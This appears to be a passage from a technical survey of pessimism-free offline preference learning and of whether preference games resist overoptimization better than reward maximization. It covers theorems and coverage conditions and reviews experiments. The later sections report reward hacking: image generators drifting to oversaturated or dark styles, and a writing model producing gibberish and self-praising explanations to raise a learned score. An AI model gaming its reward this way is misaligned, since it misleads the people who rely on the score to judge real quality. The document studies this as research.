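The stability lemma for games does not apply directly to pessimistic estimates. It requires a single payoff function for both players, so that one player's error is the negative of the other's. Pessimism lowers each player's estimated chance of winning separately, so the two chances no longer sum to 1 and the terms in the proof no longer cancel.

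Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order

min{η log N/ε, log N/ε²},

where log N measures the size of the reward class. The fast rate therefore applies only when ε is below about 1/η, which is 0.1 at η = 10 and 0.02 at η = 50. For larger values of ε, even the best algorithm follows the 1/ε² rate. Their extension to comparison data assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

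### An earlier result for general preferences

In October 2025, six months before *Beyond Pessimism*, Wu and colleagues proved a 1/ε sample bound for KL-regularized games with general preferences, also without pessimism. Their algorithm is essentially the same, except that it fits P̂ by maximum likelihood instead of least squares before outputting the regularized Nash policy of P̂. They call this greedy sampling because the learner uses its estimates as they are. Zhang and colleagues don't cite this paper, and they describe their own theorem as, to their knowledge, the first offline guarantee without pessimism for KL-regularized games.

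The two theorems assume different kinds of coverage. Wu and colleagues require the data to cover the reference policy, with a coefficient equal to the largest value of

π_ref(y | x) π_ref(y′ | x) / [μ₁(y | x) μ₂(y′ | x)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions of the first and second responses in the dataset. If both responses came from the reference policy, the coefficient is 1. They call this single-policy coverage, but it differs from the usual condition, which concerns the optimal policy. It works because every policy in the proof is within a factor of e^η of the reference policy, so data on the reference policy also say something about the learned policy and its strongest opponent.

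The price is a sample requirement that grows exponentially with η. For a shortfall of ε, the theorem asks for

8η(e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)) · C · log(|𝒫|/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C is now the coefficient for the reference policy. The factor in front of C is about 95,000 at η = 1 and 2 × 10³⁹ at η = 10. With C = 1 and a logarithm of 20, a shortfall of 0.05 would take 38 million comparisons even at η = 1. PELHF's bound needs about 1.9 million under the same sampling.

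Most of this cost is avoidable in a preference game. Wu and colleagues compare the learned policy with a best response to its strongest opponent, which adds the e^(8η) term. Symmetry allows the direct formula from the start of the previous proof, where the shortfall is η⁻¹ KL(π̂ ‖ BR(π̂)). That divergence is at most η²/2 times the mean squared error on matches between π̂ and another policy within e^η of the reference. Moving both sides of the match to the reference policy costs a factor of e^(2η), so

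shortfall ≤ (η/2) · e^(2η) · C · (mean squared error on the data).

At η = 1, the sharper estimate of the regression error reduces the factor from 95,000 to about 18 and the number of comparisons required from 38 million to about 7,400. But at η = 10 the factor is still about 12 billion, so the exponential dependence on η remains.

A fast offline rate for general preferences without pessimism already existed, so the later paper's claim to be first is too broad. Its theorem goes further by covering zero-sum games that aren't preference games and by replacing the exponential factor with a cubic one under unilateral coverage. The paper also gives a self-play algorithm.

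Wu and colleagues also analyze an online version, where each round compares one response from the current greedy policy with one from the reference policy. Its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, again with a factor of e^η. They tested this version on simulated problems with six responses and η = 1, which is the easiest case for their theory because the penalty is strong. Greedy sampling performed about as well as methods that explore deliberately, though its regret was slightly higher as training went on. They ran no offline experiments.

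### Games with more than two players

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, May 2026) extends the approach to m players whose rewards need not sum to a constant. Each player has its own reward between 0 and 1 and incurs a KL penalty for deviating from its own reference policy. The learner fits each player's reward by least squares, then uses a solver to find a Nash equilibrium of the fitted game.

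The stability lemma no longer applies because a general-sum game can have several regularized equilibria. Chen and Zhang instead consider how much one player could gain by deviating from the learned equilibrium. Errors in the fitted rewards distort the estimates of both the player's current payoff and the payoff from its best deviation. In the fitted game, the player's current policy is already its best response, so to first order these two errors are equal and cancel, leaving only a squared error. This argument requires the players to randomize independently, as they do in a Nash equilibrium, but their interests don't have to be opposed.

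The total gain available to the players is then at most of order

m η C e^(ηm) log(|𝒬|/δ)/n,

where 𝒬 is the class of reward functions. The exponential factor appears because the remaining error concerns matches against the learned policies, as in the work of Wu and colleagues. So although the 1/n rate doesn't depend on the zero-sum structure, that structure is what allows a cubic factor in its place. With two players and η = 10, mηe^(ηm) is about 10 billion.

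C again refers to the reference policies, so the data must cover every case in which one player does anything and the others follow their reference policies. Chen and Zhang argue that this is more useful than standard unilateral coverage, which depends on an equilibrium that nobody knows before solving the game. A developer knows the reference policy and can at least try to estimate how well the data cover it.

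Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-complete, and no efficient method is known. The paper's second algorithm therefore computes an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal can coordinate the players and no player gains by committing to a different policy before seeing its part of the signal. Each player repeatedly updates against the others' current policies, and the output is the mixture of all T rounds. The mixture correlates the players' actions, so the two first-order errors are averages over different distributions and don't cancel. The statistical error returns to order 1/√n, and the optimization error is of order 1/T up to a logarithmic factor.

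### Coverage and the regularized target

These results remove pessimism from the algorithm, but they don't make up for comparisons missing from the dataset. In the a-b-c example with two possible worlds, the data never include c. With a uniform reference policy and η = 10, the regularized Nash policy puts probability of about 65% on a in world 1 and about 16% in world 2. Neither least squares nor maximum likelihood can identify the right policy from these data. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming unilateral coverage, and Wu and colleagues exclude it by requiring the data to cover every response the reference policy can produce.

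If the reference policy never produced c either, the penalty would rule c out, leaving two responses that tie. The learner would then find the exact equilibrium of the regularized game, but c would still beat the equilibrium policy in raw win rate. So a fast rate with coverage of the reference policy alone doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Huang and colleagues, which concerns the von Neumann winner. That winner has to withstand opponents that the regularized game rules out.

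A strong penalty also makes the learner's target easier to reach. At η = 1, the untrained reference policy has a shortfall of at most 0.125 in any preference game. In the running example, its shortfall is 0.0026, compared with 0.0030 for the policy learned from the badly balanced dataset, so training on that dataset made the policy slightly worse. Even the exact regularized Nash policy loses 59% of its matches against an opponent who always plays A.

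A developer who wants a raw win rate within ε of the von Neumann winner's guarantee must raise η roughly like 1/ε, because the regularized solution can otherwise fall short by more than ε. Substituting this into the cubic bound gives a data requirement of order 1/ε⁴ for a fixed C, which is worse than PELHF's 1/ε². The 1/n rate is an improvement for a developer who wants the regularized policy itself at a fixed, fairly small η.

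## Whether preference games resist overoptimization better than reward maximization

Pessimism and KL penalties can protect both preference games and reward maximization from errors in the fitted model. Some researchers also claim that preference games are inherently harder to overoptimize. Munos and colleagues list the potential to avoid reward hacking, another term for overoptimization, as an advantage of optimizing preferences directly. However, Ye and colleagues write that solving the game for a fitted preference model typically leads to severe overoptimization.

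The claim that preference games resist overoptimization better than reward maximization rests on several separate arguments. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, while rewards have no upper limit. Munos and colleagues add that a pairwise model can fit preferences that no reward function fits, so the policy has less model error to exploit. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy and colleagues emphasize that the opponent improves with the policy, and compare the changing reward to a curriculum. Both papers also argue that equilibria are often mixed, which preserves diversity where a reward maximizer would settle on one response.

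### The same mistake in a game and in a reward

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and E. People like A and B equally and prefer either of them to E 90% of the time. The fitted preference model gets the tie right but wrongly predicts that E beats each of the others with probability 0.9. A Bradley–Terry reward model can make the same mistake by giving E a reward log 9 (about 2.2) higher than the other two, so both methods then work from the same information.

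With a uniform reference policy and η = 5, the regularized Nash policy is e^(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4, times as likely to play E as A, because E's fitted win rate is 0.4 higher than A's against any opponent. The reward maximizer is 9⁵, or 59,049, times as likely to play E as A. The last column of the table gives each policy's true win rate against an opponent who always plays A.

| Method | η | Probability of E | KL from reference | True win rate against A |
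|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference game | 5 | 0.787 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Reward maximization | 5 | 0.99997 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward maximization | 0.91 | 0.787 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

A fair comparison has to match the policies' KL divergence from the reference policy, not their η, because the two methods measure payoffs in different units. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' win rates against any opponent is at most a quarter of the gap between their rewards, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. A reward maximizer with the same η therefore always optimizes at least four times as hard, which makes the game look much more resistant here. At η = 0.91, the reward maximizer produces the same policy as the game, and raising the game's η to about 27.5 produces the reward maximizer's 0.99997.

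*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies the regularized Nash policy as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favor better responses without always choosing the best one. In this example, that randomness comes entirely from the KL penalty, and reward maximization with a KL penalty has it too.

Because win rates are bounded, the game can still do better than reward maximization at equal KL divergence when the model's errors differ greatly in size. Suppose there are two equally common prompts with two responses each, and the reference policy is uniform. On the first prompt, the model correctly predicts that the better response wins 90% of the time. On the second, it wrongly gives the worse response a reward 10 higher than the better one, which corresponds to a win rate of 99.995%. At η = 5, the game plays the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt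 and the worse response 92% of the time on the second. A reward maximizer with the same average KL divergence plays the better response only 73% of the time on the first prompt and the worse response 99% of the time on the second, because the large reward gap on the second prompt accounts for most of its KL divergence. However, a developer could get much the same benefit by capping the reward or passing it through a sigmoid, without solving for an equilibrium.

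Without a KL penalty, the game does not prevent overoptimization in the A-B-E example. If the fitted model has E beating every other response, always playing E is the only equilibrium, because any policy that sometimes plays something else loses to E. This holds even if the fitted win rates are only 0.51. The true duality gap of always playing E is 0.8, because A actually beats E 90% of the time.

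### When a stronger opponent helps

In the A-B-E example, the incentive to play E instead of A does not change as E becomes more common. E's fitted win rate falls from 0.77 against the uniform policy to 0.59 against the regularized Nash policy, but A's falls by the same amount, from 0.37 to 0.19.

A stronger opponent does help when the mistake concerns only weak responses. Suppose that 80% of the responses in a dataset are a weak answer W, 10% are a good answer G, and 10% are an answer E that is long but not very good. The fitted model correctly predicts that G beats E 60% of the time and W 70% of the time, but it wrongly predicts that E beats W 99% of the time. The Borda scores on these data are 0.88 for E and 0.67 for G, so a Bradley–Terry reward maximizer picks E. The unregularized game picks G, which beats both alternatives, because E's exaggerated advantage over W matters less as the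 policy stops writing W.

An experiment by Munos and colleagues shows how much the choice of opponent matters. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using the same preference model and settings but different opponents, and had PaLM 2 judge the results. One opponent was a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, which is the basis of their Nash-MD algorithm. The table gives win rates in percent.

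| Opponent during training | Against the reference policy | Against an ordinary RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, fixed | 94.3 | 14.8 |
| Current policy (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 |
| Mixture with 12.5% weight on the reference | 98.2 | 59.8 |

The policy trained against a fixed opponent did worst, even at beating that opponent. This supports training against a stronger opponent, but not as a way to restrain the policy. Once a policy beats a weak opponent in nearly every match, its win rate can barely rise, and the KL penalty keeps it from moving much further. Against a stronger opponent, the policy can still raise its win rate by moving further, which could expose it to more of the preference model's errors. The experiment matched the penalty coefficient for these policies but not their KL divergence. Munos and colleagues also say that the comparison with RLHF isn't meant to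 show that either approach is superior, since the two rely on different learned models.

Self-play makes it harder to see the learned score diverging from true quality, which is one symptom of overoptimization. A policy always wins half its matches against its own copy, so the learned score it optimizes doesn't rise during training. To detect the divergence, a developer has to measure both the learned score and true quality against a fixed opponent.

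### Flexibility and diversity

The argument about model fit is strongest with unlimited data. An accurate preference model then captures the cycle in the running example, while a reward maximizer trained on uniform data still always plays A.

With a finite dataset, the extra flexibility also creates more room for error. Ignoring an additive constant, a reward function for 1,000 responses has 999 free parameters, while an unrestricted preference function has 499,500. Suppose the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with A beating B 90% of the time and B beating C 70% of the time, so that A beats C about 95% of the time. The data contain a thousand comparisons of A with B, a thousand of B with C, and three of A with C. A reward model can combine the two large samples to estimate A's win rate over C with a standard error of about 0.005. A preference model with no such structure must rely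 on the three direct comparisons, which give a standard error of about 0.12. A policy can easily exploit such a large error, so a flexible model may need better coverage to be as safe as a reward model.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the argument about diversity with two options, each preferred by half the population. A slight estimation error gives one option a higher reward, so a reward maximizer chooses it almost exclusively and leaves half the population unsatisfied. But the unregularized game has the same weakness, because its equilibrium always chooses the favored option even when the fitted win rate is only 0.51.

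With a KL penalty and η = 10, the game would choose the favored option 52.5% of the time and the reward maximizer 59.9% of the time. Lowering the reward maximizer's η to 2.5 removes the difference. The game preserves more diversity when preferences form a cycle, since the equilibrium then has to randomize. But if the model wrongly rates a single response above everything in the cycle, the equilibrium shifts to that response, just as it does to E.

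### Tests of accuracy, noise and cycles

The cleanest comparison of preference models with Bradley–Terry reward models is still Ye and colleagues' 2024 test on RewardBench. Their LLaMA3-8B preference model beat its Bradley–Terry counterpart by 7 points on reasoning, and a pair based on the smaller Gemma-2B showed a similar gap, 80.7% to 74.2%. The difference is probably due to the model class, because nothing else changed within each pair and Ye and colleagues had tuned the settings mainly for the reward models.

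The training data contained little mathematics or code, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the preference model may generalize better to unfamiliar material. That would help, because optimization often leads a policy to responses unlike those in the data. However, the advantage did not extend to difficult chat questions, where the two kinds of model were within 0.3 percentage points of each other for both base models. The comparison also didn't involve training a policy, so we can't tell from it how easily optimization would exploit either model's remaining mistakes.

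Swamy and colleagues trained policies to test SPO. The paper's abstract describes the method as robust to stochastic preferences, but the results with randomly flipped labels don't show an advantage for the game. The two methods differed in both their objective and their use of a learned model, since only the baseline fitted a model to the comparisons.

SPO had a clear advantage in the small three-option problems when preferences were cyclic. A larger test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The preferences favored ending farther from the center and were cyclic in the robot's final direction, with each direction losing to those just ahead of it. During training, the robot's final position traced full circles, as the equilibrium requires on average. But this variety was spread over the course of training, so a single saved policy might still go in only one direction.

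Another test rewarded high performance only if the robot held back during the last quarter of each run. SPO consistently learned to do this, while the baseline often struggled. The baseline's reward model scored each step separately, so it couldn't represent that condition.

None of these tests measures overoptimization of a fixed learned preference model, because SPO received its comparisons from the simulated judge throughout training. The tests also don't compare methods at equal KL divergence from a reference policy, since SPO's objective has no such policy.

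### Turning image scores into win rates

More direct evidence comes from 2025 experiments with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This RL algorithm samples several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt.

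Training with rewards from HPSv2, a model that scores one image at a time, kept raising the scores, but the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. Another scoring model, UnifiedReward, pushed the images toward an unnaturally dark style. Pref-GRPO instead has a pairwise judge compare every pair of images in the group and rewards each image with its share of wins, the same kind of reward that SPO uses.

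Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates by counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner, which changes the objective but not the learned model. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether images follow their prompts.

| Training reward | Change from the UnifiedReward run | UniGenBench | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
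| None (starting model) | – | 61.30 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | – | 63.62 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | Objective | 64.32 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge's win rates | Objective and learned model | 69.46 | 6.52 |

The new objective accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.84-point gain over the UnifiedReward run, and the rest came with the pairwise judge. Wang and colleagues still call the objective the key stabilizing factor because the converted scores greatly reduced the drift toward dark images, but their evidence for this is mainly a set of sample images. The automatic quality scores are weak evidence either way, since they were higher for the HPSv2 model than for the starting model despite the HPSv2 model's obvious oversaturation. The HPSv2 model's UniGenBench score, however, fell to 58.77.

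Converting scores to win rates also doesn't change the unregularized optimum. The image with the highest score beats every other image, so always producing it is both the equilibrium and the reward maximum. Any protection against overoptimization must therefore come from the KL penalty, the path of training, or when it stops.

Wang and colleagues attribute the hacking to an "illusory advantage", in which similar images get nearly identical scores and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large training signals. This can't fully explain why converting scores to win rates helped, because eight images with different scores have win rates of 0, 1/7 and so on up to 1, however close the scores are. The conversion does reduce the influence of outliers. If one image scores far above seven equal ones, its reward after GRPO's normalization is about 2.6, but if eight distinct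 scores are converted to win rates first, the top image always gets about 1.5.

GRPO's normalization removes the mismatch in units from the A-B-E example, since multiplying all the scores by ten would have no effect. But the policies could still end up at different distances from the starting model, and Wang and colleagues did not match the policies' KL divergence from it.

They also flipped 10% of the pairwise judge's verdicts at random. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the score-based runs. But random flips mostly average out over many comparisons, whereas overoptimization exploits a judge's consistent mistakes. Pairwise comparisons also raised the time to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

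### A pairwise judge for writing

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, report an even larger difference for a language model. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base on mainly Chinese writing tasks, once using GRPO with a scalar reward model and once using a pairwise judge that writes out criteria and a critique before it scores two responses. With the judge, a response gets a reward of 1 if it beats a randomly chosen response from its group and −1 otherwise, which amounts to estimating SPO's reward from a single opponent.

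| Measure | Scalar reward | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| In-house writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Average response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of redundant explanation | 417 | 58 |

The redundant explanations are passages in which the model praises or justifies its own answer. Some of the scalar-trained model's responses also turned into gibberish early in training, and Jia and colleagues attribute its high WritingBench score to reward hacking. The in-house test did penalize these responses, even though it also uses a scalar reward model, which Jia and colleagues had trained on human judgments of responses to the test prompts. A scalar model can therefore penalize this kind of failure if it is trained on suitable data.

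The difference was much smaller when both methods started from a model that Jia and colleagues had already fine-tuned. The pairwise version scored 3.93 and the scalar version 3.69. On 166 test cases, human evaluators preferred the pairwise version 28 times and the scalar version 18 times, and rated the other 120 as ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the human evaluation is only weak evidence that the pairwise version is better.

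These runs can't show which change made the difference, because the objective, the model class, the data and details of the RL algorithm all changed at once. The scalar reward model was trained on about 200,000 comparisons of all kinds, while the pairwise judge was trained on about 10,000 writing comparisons that Jia and colleagues had selected for quality. The runs were also not compared at equal KL divergence.

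Before policy training, the pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. The policy trained with the pairwise judge nevertheless scored higher on the in-house test. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, which is all that RewardBench measures, is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a judge withstands optimization.

Pairwise judges also have biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Jia and colleagues used to generate initial training examples, gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. Their own judge at first favored the second response, and further training largely corrected this. Averaging the verdicts for both orders removes this order bias, but not a preference for longer answers.

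Pairwise comparison doesn't guarantee resistance to verbosity bias, though *UniCreative* (2026) gives this resistance as a reason for comparing creative writing in pairs. In Gupta and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, Nash-EMA trained against a fixed preference model and produced much longer answers than P3O.
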